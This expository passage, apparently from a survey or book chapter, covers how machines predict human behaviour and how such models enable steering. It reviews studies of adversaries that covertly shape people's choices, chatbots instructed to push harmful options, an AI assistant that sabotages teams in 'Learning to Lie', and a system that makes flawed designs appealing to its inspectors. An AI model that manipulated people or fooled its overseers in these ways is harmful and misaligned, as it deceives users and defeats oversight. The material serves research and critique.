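where Y is the outcome, E its average and x what the system knows about the person. The simplest method fits one model to people who received the action and another to people who did not, then subtracts one prediction from the other. For example, a tutoring program might send homework reminders to a random half of its pupils. Diligent pupils finish their homework 90% of the time without a reminder and 91% with one, while struggling pupils go from 40% to 55%. An ordinary forecasting model would pick out the diligent pupils as the likeliest to finish after a reminder. A treatment-effect model would pick out the struggling ones, among whom 100 reminders produce 15 more finished assignments instead of one.

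Treatment effects are harder to learn than outcomes. The analyst can't see how the same pupil would act both with and without a reminder, so she can check her estimates of the effect only for groups. With 500 pupils in each half and a completion rate of around 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points, and it grows if she divides the pupils into smaller groups.

If there was no lottery, she can try to correct for the way people chose. In the lane-change example, she would weight each driver who faced an edging car by the inverse of the chance of facing one, which was 80% for courteous drivers and 20% for pushy ones. This gives 60% again, but she has to know which drivers were courteous. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) takes another approach, comparing several settings in which experimenters have intervened on different variables and looking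 for predictors whose relationship with the outcome stays the same. The interventions needn't hold a variable at a fixed value, which makes the method more practical outside a laboratory.

None of this helps predict how people will respond to an action that nobody has tried. A company can send reminders at random to see what people do, but it can't safely have its cars cut in front of people at random on a motorway.

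### When people learn what the machine does

Randomised data can also go out of date, because people adapt. The economist Robert Lucas raised this problem in 1976 about the equations that governments used for forecasting. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. But if the pattern arose because inflation took firms and workers by surprise, it will disappear once they expect higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. The Lucas critique is that an equation fitted under one government policy may fail under another, because people act partly on what they expect the government to do.

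The same could happen on the road. Suppose drivers gain 1 unit by cutting in front of another car and lose 20 in a collision, and think that one driver in ten won't brake for them. Cutting in then has an expected value of −1, and noisy rationality with β = 1 predicts that they do it 27% of the time. Now a company introduces easily recognisable cars that always brake. Once drivers notice that they do, the expected value of cutting in front of one rises to 1, and the predicted rate rises to 73%. An experiment in the cars' first week, before drivers had noticed, would have measured a rate of about 27%, no matter how many drivers took part.

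Lucas wanted economists to model things that stay the same when government policy changes, such as people's tastes. For the drivers, this means estimating their reward function and planner instead of fitting their policy directly. The critique therefore supports agent models, but the analyst has to be right about what stays the same. If most drivers never notice that the cars always brake, 27% will remain the better forecast.

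A machine can also make its forecasts come true by changing what people do. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how an online platform could reduce its apparent prediction error by pushing users towards the behaviour it had predicted. The next section covers this kind of deliberate steering.

### Errors that grow along a plan

To choose a plan, a robot has to predict several of a person's movements in a row, and each prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose a model gets a fraction ε of single movements wrong in situations like those in its training data. As with behaviour cloning, one mistake can lead to a situation that the data don't cover, and in the worst case every later prediction is wrong too. The chance that prediction number t is wrong is then at most tε, so the expected number of errors over T movements is at most

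ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε = 1%, the worst case is 0.55 errors for 10 movements and 2.1 for 20, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if the error rate stayed at 1%. Doubling the length of the plan almost quadruples the worst case. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell for this growth with the square of the plan's length. Real forecasts often do better, for instance because a driver who has drifted towards the edge of her lane usually steers back.

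Planning creates another problem. The robot searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan may look best only because the model is wrong about it.

### The merging experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested how much these problems matter by having a simulated robot car merge in front of a simulated driver. The robot starts ahead of her in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes further on. It earns the most reward by moving into the left lane in front of her, because she will slow down to make room. It can also wait for her to pass, which is safe but slower.

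The simulated driver is the planning program described at the start, which weighs progress, comfort and distance from other cars. It plans five steps ahead and is given the robot's plan. The agent model makes exactly the same assumptions and only has to learn the weight of each consideration. The pattern-based alternative, which Swamy and colleagues call a black box, is a neural network that predicts the driver's movements from the recent past and the robot's plan. With either model, the robot searches for the plan that will earn it the most reward given the driver's predicted response. A fifth, "model-free" method learns by trial and error what the robot should do, without predicting the driver at all.

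| Method | Source of its data about her reactions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent model | A car driving past at constant speed | Merged in front from the start |
| Black box, off-policy | The same | Kept waiting for her to pass |
| Black box, on-policy | The robot's own attempts, with repeated retraining | Kept waiting for her to pass |
| Black box, ideal exploration | The robot's own attempts and the best possible plan | Reached the agent model's reward with about 10 times the data |
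| Model-free | Trial and error | Much lower reward, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The agent model succeeded before it had any data on how she reacts to other cars. The researchers had first trained it and the black boxes on recordings of her driving alone, and at that stage their predictions were very similar except in how they changed with the robot's plan. The network's training data contained no examples of her reacting to anything, so its forecast stayed almost the same whatever the robot did, and waiting seemed to be the robot's best option. The agent model included a term for keeping away from other cars, so it predicted that she would slow down.

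The on-policy black box first planned to let her pass, so its new data showed only what she did when the robot let her pass. Those data gave it no reason to expect her to make room, so it went on waiting. Occasional random merges might have helped, but the robot would have had to try them on her without knowing how she would react. The version with ideal exploration avoided this problem through an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the true driver program to work out the best plan and showed the network her responses to it. According to Swamy and colleagues, it still let her pass first on average, so it may not have caught up completely.

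The agent model's head start was partly luck. Recordings of somebody driving alone contain no information about how much she dislikes being close to other cars, but training happened to leave the model's weight for that dislike above zero. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the agent model could have failed as the black-box models did, given a different starting point and data in which the robot had no influence on her.

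### Drivers who break the assumptions

An agent model of a real driver would be wrong in many ways, so the researchers changed the simulated driver but kept the agent model's assumptions the same. Some of the changed drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or could accelerate and turn only half as hard. Others swerved away as soon as the robot angled towards their lane, or panicked and stopped when a car came within two lengths behind them. The most hostile driver wanted to be in front of the robot, which drew her to the space the robot needed.

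The agent model did better at first with all of them. With enough data, the black boxes caught up in most cases but never overtook it, even though the agent model's predictions were no better. It wrongly expected the hostile driver to slow down a lot. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and over those steps merging was worthwhile only if she did slow down. Over the whole drive, however, merging earned more reward than waiting, even though she slowed less than expected. The agent model's error therefore compensated for the robot's short planning horizon, while a more accurate forecast would have made the robot wait. Swamy and colleagues warn that in other tasks such errors could just as easily make the plan worse. A real company could hardly rely on the two flaws offsetting each other, especially near a driver who is trying to get in front.

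The researchers also trained the models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. The agent model generally transferred better than the black-box models. Several of the changes made the driver slower, so the merge that the agent model recommended became easier. The black-box models faced situations unlike their training data and predicted badly.

An earlier version of the work, from January 2019, was less favourable to agent models. The robot had to pass the driver from behind, ideally by making her move aside. The off-policy black box failed again, but the on-policy one learned to pass and almost matched the agent model, using about 100 times as much data. The next table shows which did better in the end with each changed driver.

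| Driver | Better model |
|---|---|
| Has blind spots | Agent model |
| Dislikes having cars in her blind spots | Agent model |
| Swerves if the robot angles towards her lane | Agent model |
| Accelerates and turns half as hard | Agent model |
| Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black box, after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead | Black box, after 500 samples |
| Panics and stops | Black box, by a wide margin |

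Swamy and colleagues concluded at the time that, past a certain point, an agent model is too wrong to compete with a black-box model that has enough data. They later replaced the task because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. The human driver would move over if the robot drove up behind her. This probably also explains why on-policy data were enough in January. Just driving forward provoked the reaction the robot needed to learn about, whereas in the merging task the robot had to take a risk first.

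Every driver in both versions was a program, and the original driver matched the agent model's assumptions exactly. The experiments therefore show how the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail with human drivers. Swamy and colleagues themselves expect black-box methods to do better on average if they have enough of the right data.

### Robots that notice a bad fit

A robot with a wrong agent model can at least detect that its predictions are failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tests the precaution described earlier on a small drone, treating β as a measure of how far to trust the model. The drone assumes that a person is walking straight to a known place, and after each step it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of about ten values of β.

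To simplify the calculation, suppose β is either 10 or 0.05. At each step the person can go straight or sideways, and going sideways is 0.5 units worse. She goes straight 99.3% of the time if β = 10, but only 50.6% if β = 0.05. If the drone starts by giving the two values equal probability, three straight steps raise the probability of the high value to 0.88 and lower the predicted chance of a sideways step next to 6%. If she then steps sideways, the probability of the high value drops to 0.09, and the predicted chance of another sideways step rises to 45%. The drone's confidence that β is high builds over several steps but drops after a single sideways one, as a cautious designer would want.

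Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated drone flights around the recordings. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, estimating β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, a drone that estimated β usually kept further away than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10, and still arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the drone that estimated β kept about the same distance as the others and arrived several seconds sooner. The two fixed values are extremes, so the study doesn't show whether a sensible fixed value in between would have done as well.

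This method deals with a poor model but not with the machine's own influence. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people ignore the drone, and people in a recording can't react to it anyway. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of the approach with people who could react. A robot drove among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. A graphics processor simulated 8,192 possible futures for each person and updated the forecasts for five people 11 times a second. At first these futures filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious, so the researchers added the assumption that people standing still would not suddenly walk off fast. The robot still had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking and in the model. They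 also noticed that people often changed course because of the robot, which the model doesn't represent.

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) models this reaction directly. It assumes that a person also predicts what the robot will do, using her own estimates of its top speed and the distance it keeps. The program infers these estimates from her movements and revises them from one encounter to the next, so it can represent somebody who keeps well away at first and comes closer once she trusts the robot. In simulations, its forecasts were more accurate than those of two neural networks and two simple rules, and only its error fell over repeated encounters. But the researchers had scripted the simulated people to change in this way, and they did not retrain the neural networks for the comparison.

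They then had ten people pass a robot in a doorway 20 times each. There were no collisions, and the robot got through faster when a person behaved consistently. One participant always went first after the fifth round, while another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. Liao and colleagues report no results for other methods in this test, so it shows that the program can work with real people but not that it works better than a simpler one. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) argues that if a robot ignores people's predictions about it, both sides end up taking unnecessary detours, which is a reason to expect some benefit.

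### Forecasting road users

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) divides methods for forecasting people's movements into three groups. Physics-based methods use an equation to extend the present motion. The simplest of them predicts that a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second will be 4.2 metres further on in 3 seconds. Pattern-based methods learn typical paths from recordings. Planning-based methods are agent models. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) uses the same division, except that its learned methods are all deep neural networks.

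All three can ignore how the forecasting car affects other drivers. In dense traffic, the car may then predict that every gap will close and find no safe way to move, which engineers call the frozen robot problem. More accurate forecasts don't solve this if they still leave out other drivers' reactions to the car. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) therefore trained a network to answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

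Several research systems from 2026 use SMART, a network that works much like a language model, to predict how other road users would respond to a planned action. SMART divides every road user's movement into half-second pieces and predicts each one's next piece from everything that has happened so far. To test a plan, the system replaces its own car's predicted pieces with the planned ones and lets the network continue the scene. The forecasts for the other cars then depend on the plan, although nobody has given the network a reward function or a planner for them.

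Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, do this for five rough plans at a time, such as a quick or a slow lane change. They then adjust each plan without repeating the forecast, assuming that other drivers respond to what a car is evidently trying to do and not to its exact path. They also ran the system with two simpler kinds of forecast to measure how much the reactive forecasts help. The scores are out of 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

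| Forecast of other road users | Lane changes | Difficult mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, depends on the car's plan | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| Learned, ignores the car's plan | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Constant speed and direction | 85.3 | 84.1 |

Reactive forecasts helped in lane changes, where the car has to influence other cars, and made no real difference in the mixed scenarios. The gain over the learned forecasts that ignored the car's plan came entirely from faster progress. There were only 30 lane-change scenarios, so a complete failure in one would lower the score by 3.3 points. The simulator also controls the other cars with a simple formula for following the vehicle in front, which makes their reactions more uniform than those of human drivers.

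Distelzweig and colleagues also found evidence that planners exploit errors in a forecast. Their system normally penalises a plan for departing from the rough plan used to make the forecast. Without this penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time margin before a possible collision fell by more than 6 points in both tests. The adjusted plans relied on reactions that the network had predicted for the rough plan.

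A forecast that depends on the car's plan can still give the observed probability instead of the intervened one. SMART learns from recordings of traffic in which drivers chose when to edge over. If they mostly did so when they could see the other driver would let them in, the network will overestimate how often drivers yield, as in the 78% example. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns more generally that making a prediction depend on an action doesn't by itself show how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

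Another reason such planners may drive too aggressively is that they treat the car as a leader to whom everybody else adapts, as Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. Human drivers often check first whether the other car will yield, by inching forward and watching whether it slows down. Mustafa and colleagues try to reproduce this behaviour by having SMART generate several possible reactions to each plan. A plan whose outcome is very uncertain tends to have a high expected cost, so the planner favours movements that will soon show what the other driver intends. In simulations, this was safer and more efficient than planning around fixed forecasts. Inching forward would also have helped the on-policy black box in the merging experiment, which never tested the driver and so never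 learned that she would make room.

Some recent systems don't forecast other road users explicitly. TerraZero, which Distelzweig and colleagues include in their comparison, learns to drive by practising against copies of itself, much like the model-free method that did badly in the merging experiment. It scored 94.2 on a large set of ordinary scenarios, against INTERACT's 93.2. It also scored higher on 80 unusual scenarios (70.9 to 58.3), but INTERACT scored higher on the full set of 335 from which these came (79.1 to 71.3). Model-free learning can therefore compete when simulated practice takes little enough computation. However, a program that has practised only against itself may have learned to rely on reactions that human drivers don't show, as happened with conventions in Diplomacy.

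## Steering people's choices with a model of them

If a model predicts how a person will respond to each action a machine might take, the machine can search for the one that gets the response its owner wants. Researchers have tested this most directly with a very simple game.

### Twenty-five rewards on each button

A player chooses between two buttons 100 times. Before each choice, a computer decides whether each button will pay a cent if she presses it. Afterwards she learns only whether the button she pressed paid. The computer must place exactly 25 rewards on each button over the session. The goal is to get her to press one button, the target, as often as possible. She knows nothing about this and tries to earn as much as she can.

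Because the buttons hold equally many rewards, any influence has to come from the timing. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, calculate that there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance. An intuitive choice is to put the target's rewards first and the other button's last, which should create a good first impression. To do better, a designer needs to know how players learn. Q-learning, a standard process model, keeps an estimate Q of what each button pays and updates the estimate for the button the player has just pressed:

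new Q = Q + α(reward − Q)

It then chooses by noisy rationality. Suppose that α = 0.3, β = 5 and both estimates start at 0. One reward on the target raises its estimate to 0.3 and the chance that the player presses it again to 82%. That chance falls to 74% after one unrewarded press and 68% after two. The other button's estimate stays at 0 as long as pressing it is never rewarded, so an occasional reward on the target is enough to keep the player choosing the target most of the time.

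Dan and Loewenstein ran simulations with players that followed Q-learning exactly. The first-impression schedule got them to press the target 55% of the time, and a schedule optimised for Q-learning got 64%. A schedule optimised for a rival model called CATIE got only 53%. When the computer could adapt to the player's choices during the game, it reached 70% with the right model and 52% with the wrong one. A designer with a wrong model can therefore do worse than one who uses a rule of thumb.

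### An adversary trained on a simulated player

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a pattern-based model instead. They fitted a small recurrent network to the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. They then trained an adversary program to place rewards for this simulated player, and gave the program a point each time the player pressed the target. Before each choice, the adversary received the network's summary of the player's history, the trial number and the number of rewards it had already placed. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people.

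When 157 new people played against the finished adversary, they pressed the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new recruits may have differed from the people in the original data. The adversary may also have exploited errors in the network, much as the self-driving planners in the previous section exploited errors in their forecasts. The adversary searched for unusual sequences of rewards, but the network had learned only from ordinary ones. The researchers kept the network small to limit this problem.

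The researchers had to study simulated games to find out what the adversary was doing. It began with a run of rewards on the target button. Once the player was regularly choosing that button, the adversary assigned the other button's rewards to trials when the player was unlikely to press it, which used them up without the player noticing. It also spaced out the target's rewards to save some for later, and added more whenever the player switched away. Some simulated players tried the other button, got nothing and went straight back to the target. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other button just after they had left it.

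Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learning players. It got those players to press the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human data reached only 55.2% with Q-learning players. Each adversary had evidently learned tactics that suited one kind of player. However, no real people faced the adversary trained on Q-learning players, so the comparison assumes that the network is a good enough substitute for them.

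### Mistakes and trust

The same method worked in two other tasks. In one, people saw a series of 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see how people responded. It placed more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes, but still spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have made people more careful. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order.

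The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to data from 232 people whose trustee had returned random shares, then used it to train two adversaries with different aims.

The first adversary used a fitted model of people to try to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned more than the random trustee had. The second used a fitted model to try to make the two players' totals equal. It also began generously, because a trustee can't equalise a round in which the investor sends very little. If she sends 4 units, she keeps 16 and the trustee has only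 12 to share. If she sends 10, the trustee can return 10 of the 30 and both end up with 20. With 155 people, the second adversary left a smaller gap between the players than either the first adversary or the random trustee.

### The choice engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein announced an open competition on the two-button game to find out whether designers do better with quantitative models of learning or with qualitative psychological principles. Teams could enter a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic program that placed each reward in response to the player's earlier choices. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online. Each person played against one entry, and the organisers assigned more players to entries that were doing well.

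In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude that the quantitative approach was the most successful. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule relied on CATIE, a process model by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev that combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends in payoffs. This schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition.

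This conclusion seems to hold only for static schedules. The best entry in the competition was a dynamic program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), designed by Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students. They had been trying out static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The two students guessed that people enjoy following a pattern, and designed RaCaS to supply one.

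Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe how RaCaS works. At first it rewards every second press of the target button, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops until she returns to the target. RaCaS places the other button's rewards on trials when she seems committed to the target, or leaves them for the end. The 262 people who played against RaCaS pressed the target 69.8% of the time, about 5 percentage points more than with the best static schedule.

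Even among static schedules, the quantitative approach won narrowly. *Behind RaCaS*, by one of the program's designers, gives about 64% for their best static schedule and reports no significant difference from the winner. They had designed that schedule by intuition too. Technion UK's larger claim may refer to intuitive schedules as a group. The overall result doesn't show that hunches are generally better than models either, since it depends on who entered and how well they used their models.

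It is also unclear why RaCaS worked. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think that people value regularity for its own sake, but acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could explain the result equally well. RaCaS also hid the other button's rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did. Separating the effect of regularity from that of hiding would have required a version that hid rewards in the same way but rewarded the target button irregularly.

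Players won slightly fewer rewards because of their loyalty. They averaged about 25, no more than they would have won by pressing at random. Those who divided their presses fairly evenly won 28, and the rest won 24.6.

### Comparing the two studies

| Schedule | Basis | Adapts to the player | Presses on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Network fitted to 484 people | Yes | 70% |
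| RaCaS | Hunch about regular patterns | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best static schedule | CATIE, a process model | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's static schedule | Hunches about first impressions and habits | No | About 64% |

The two studies used the same game, recruited people through the same online labour market and paid them the same amounts. But the adversary wasn't in the competition, so players weren't randomly assigned between it and the entries. A different group of recruits could easily shift the result by a few points, so the figures show only that neither the adversary nor RaCaS was clearly better. Both adapted to each player, so the static schedules aren't a fair comparison for either.

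None of these designs tests a full agent model. Q-learning comes closest, because it assumes that players want rewards and choose according to their beliefs about the buttons. But it can't represent a player who suspects a pattern and keeps pressing to test for it. If RaCaS exploited that behaviour, an agent model with richer beliefs might have led to the same tactic.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) made a closer comparison by basing the same kind of attack on two models of people. Teams worked with an AI assistant that behaved normally for 10 rounds and tried to damage their results in the next 15. The assistant chose its attacks using a cognitive model for 12 teams and a model learned from data for 13 others. Scores in both groups fell below the level projected from the first 10 rounds, but the fall was statistically significant only with the learned model. Attacks based on that model also did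 significantly more damage than those based on the cognitive model. With so few teams, the size of the difference is very uncertain. In the 2026 version of the paper, Musaffar and colleagues say that the cognitive model "does not lag too far behind".

### Detecting a rigged schedule

A player in the two-button game cannot see the rewards she missed, so she can hardly tell that somebody is steering her. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) propose detecting this steering from her behaviour. They fitted recurrent networks with only four hidden units to people's choices in the two-button and rare-shape tasks, and looked for each network's fixed points. A fixed point is the preference at which the network would settle if the same event kept happening, such as pressing a button and getting nothing.

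In the two-button game, the fixed point for unrewarded presses was −0.24 in log-odds under ordinary rewards (a probability of about 44%) and +1.11 with the adversary (about 75%). Going without a reward would normally leave a player slightly inclined to switch buttons, but with the adversary she would apparently keep her preference. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes how people respond over the long run, as well as pushing them from one trial to the next. A person's earlier behaviour also predicted how susceptible she would be (a correlation of −0.60). The roughly 36% of people who resisted had been close to indifferent between the buttons beforehand.

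The proposed audit fits such a network to each user's records and flags fixed points outside the normal range. Establishing that range requires records from people whom nobody was steering. A laboratory can collect these easily, but an auditor of a large website may find that every user has been exposed to the same algorithm for years. A fixed point could also move for innocent reasons, such as one option really being better, so a flag would justify inspecting the reward schedule but would not prove wrongdoing.

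### Explanations, chatbots and recommendations

Outside such games, a machine usually influences people through what it tells or shows them. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. In four tasks, people judged whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. With each recommendation, the system displayed a number for each feature of the case, such as the person's age or education, to show how much that feature had contributed.

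Li and Yin fitted a neural network to the decisions of 272 people. It took in the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation, and predicted the person's decision correctly 65–79% of the time, depending on the task. A second program adjusted the numbers in the explanation to make the desired decision as likely as possible. It didn't change the recommendation, and the altered numbers still had to add up to support it. The program didn't need access to the AI system that made the recommendation.

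In the first test, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair, for example by getting them to overestimate men's incomes and underestimate women's. The altered explanations significantly increased unfairness compared with two standard kinds of explanation on one of two measures in three tasks, and had a weaker effect in the toxicity task. In the second test, they used the same method to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be correct. Accuracy rose in every task except toxicity, where people already got more than 80% right. In both tests, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. This suggests they noticed nothing odd, although the ratings don't directly measure suspicion.

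Li and Yin show that explanations designed with a model of people can change decisions, but they don't show how much the model contributed. No group in their study saw explanations altered without the model, for instance by exaggerating the number for sex. The competition and *Learning to Lie* come closer to isolating the model's contribution because they compared different models used for the same purpose.

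*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which nobody fitted a model of people. The 233 participants discussed imaginary decisions with a chatbot, about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts with others. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One chatbot was meant to help. Another had instructions to promote a harmful option covertly, and a third had the same instructions plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

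In the emotional scenarios, people moved towards harmful options 42.3% of the time with the second chatbot and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the figures were about 60% for both manipulative chatbots and either 28% or 36% for the helpful one (the paper gives both). The psychological strategies therefore made little difference to decisions. Knowledge of people may still help with manipulation, but a language model has already learned a great deal about them from text, so the results suggest that a manipulator no longer needs to collect behavioural data first. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful, though 29% of those who used the third one in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of a hidden motive. Since nobody stood to lose real money or friends, people may have been less careful than usual.

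A recommender system, which chooses the videos or articles a website shows, can repeatedly influence the same person. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that such a system could have an incentive to make users more predictable, because this helps increase engagement.

Suppose a site recommends one video a day to a user, and she clicks on 40% of them when they are varied. If the site recommends only conspiracy videos, she clicks on 30% for the first ten days, then comes to like them and clicks on 60%. Over 50 days, the varied videos get 20 clicks and the conspiracy videos get 27. A system that maximises the next click will choose the varied videos. One that plans 50 days ahead will choose the conspiracy videos if its model of her is good enough to predict the change in taste, even if nobody wants her to believe in conspiracies.

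*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* discusses a remedy in which the system plans with a deliberately false model, one where its recommendations can't change certain things about the user. In the example, the system would then predict only 15 clicks from the conspiracy videos and show the mix. However, the designers would have to decide in advance which changes to exclude, and the system would still follow her tastes if they shifted by accident. The example shows only that an incentive can exist. To measure how far real recommenders change people's tastes, researchers would have to compare users randomly assigned different recommendations.

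### What counts as manipulation

Influence is not always objectionable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get around that evaluation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes looking at whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it does so intentionally, and whether the influence is covert and harmful.

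A machine can meet the second condition, intent, without having a humanlike mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses how European law should define manipulation, cites a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The two-button adversary fits this definition because it was trained to get presses on the target button and timed its rewards to get them. It also had an incentive and worked covertly.

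Covert influence is not always harmful. The trustee that equalised earnings and the explanations that made people more accurate were covert but arguably did good. They would count as manipulation under a definition based on hidden influence, but not under one that requires harm. Conversely, many people would call someone manipulative for using guilt to get her way, even if she did so openly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covertness generally means more manipulation, but warns against linking the two too closely.

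With an agent model, manipulation can also be defined as influence that makes people act against their own goals. If a sign truthfully tells the walker on her way to the café that the main street is closed, she takes the lane behind the church and avoids a wasted trip. If the sign is false, she takes the same lane, but her walk is 2 units longer than necessary. An agent model represents this loss because it includes her goal. A pattern-based model may predict the turn equally well in both cases, but it doesn't represent whether the sign helped or harmed her.

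A machine that optimises against a pattern-based model may end up bypassing people's reasons, because its search treats a good argument, a misleading number and a well-timed reward alike, as inputs that change the probability of a response, and picks whichever works best. The designers may not know which weakness it has found. An agent model at least gives them an estimate of how well off the person is by her own standards, which they can protect, for instance by forbidding any message predicted to lower it.

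The definition depends on knowing the person's reward function, which her behaviour alone doesn't determine, so a manipulator could always claim that she was getting what she wanted. It is also unclear how the definition applies when the influence changes her goals. The user who acquires a taste for conspiracy videos, for example, is worse off by her old tastes but perhaps better off by her new ones. The definition also permits lies told for a person's own good, unless designers add a rule against deception.

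An agent model can also help someone manipulate people. Predicting from data how walkers react to false signs requires putting up some signs or finding records of similar tricks. An agent model can predict the detour before anyone has tried the trick, for the same reason that it could predict what the walker would do when the street really closed. A blackmailer can also use knowledge of what a person values to choose what to threaten.

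### The case for modelling people less

Some researchers have concluded that advanced AI systems would be safer if they knew less about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that safety researchers should put more work into systems that don't model human preferences and thinking. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's.

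Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI system's work can be harder to check when the system has a model of the people checking it. Suppose a city asks a system to design its public transport, and experts inspect the design. Say that 30% of the designs the system might produce are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones look good to the experts. A design that passes the inspection then has a 66% chance of being good. But if the system uses a model of the experts to make its designs appealing, 90% of the bad designs may look good too. An approved design then has a 30% chance of being good, the same as before the inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past tests instead of the subject, which makes her score a worse measure of what she knows.

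They also consider modelling people to be very close to manipulating them, because a system that can predict its overseers' errors has much of what it needs to exploit those errors. They worry that detailed knowledge of human values could make a mistake in building the system more harmful. If a programmer accidentally reverses a sign, a system meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them, whereas one meant to solve puzzles would only solve them badly. If a system cares about human values, outsiders may also threaten those values to control it. Finally, they worry that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

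*Thoughts on Human Models* also describes the difficulties of building AI without models of people. An AI that designs a transport system for people can hardly avoid learning something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. If the AI has no model of what people want, somebody has to specify each task completely, and such specifications tend to leave out things that matter. Engineers who reject bad designs and adjust the system until one passes may also gradually select for designs that fool them, even if the AI knows nothing about people, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be with human models.

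Skeptics reply that the task largely determines how much a system learns about people. A system that solves physics problems needs to know little about people even if they train it, while one that sells insurance will learn about its customers however it is trained. If people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, they can catch errors they would otherwise miss, but the system also learns more about them. A very capable system with its own goals could start studying people as soon as that became useful, so its initial ignorance might not protect anyone for long.

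The argument looks stronger if overseers can examine what a system is computing. They might be able to check that a physics program isn't reasoning about people. If a system has to reason about people, they would need to tell helpful predictions from manipulative ones. That is much harder, because both may use the same model of people.

For general assistants, the choice of whether to include a model of people has largely been made already. Kumar and Garrabrant noted that such a model is more likely to develop from training on human text and video than from training in an artificial environment, and today's leading assistants learn from enormous amounts of human text. A recommender could still steer people without an explicit model of them. Dezfouli and colleagues needed a simulated player only because they couldn't run hundreds of thousands of trials on real players. A website with millions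 of users can run that many in a day, and could learn by trial and error what keeps people clicking without predicting what any of them will do.

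## Predicting what people do and inferring what they want

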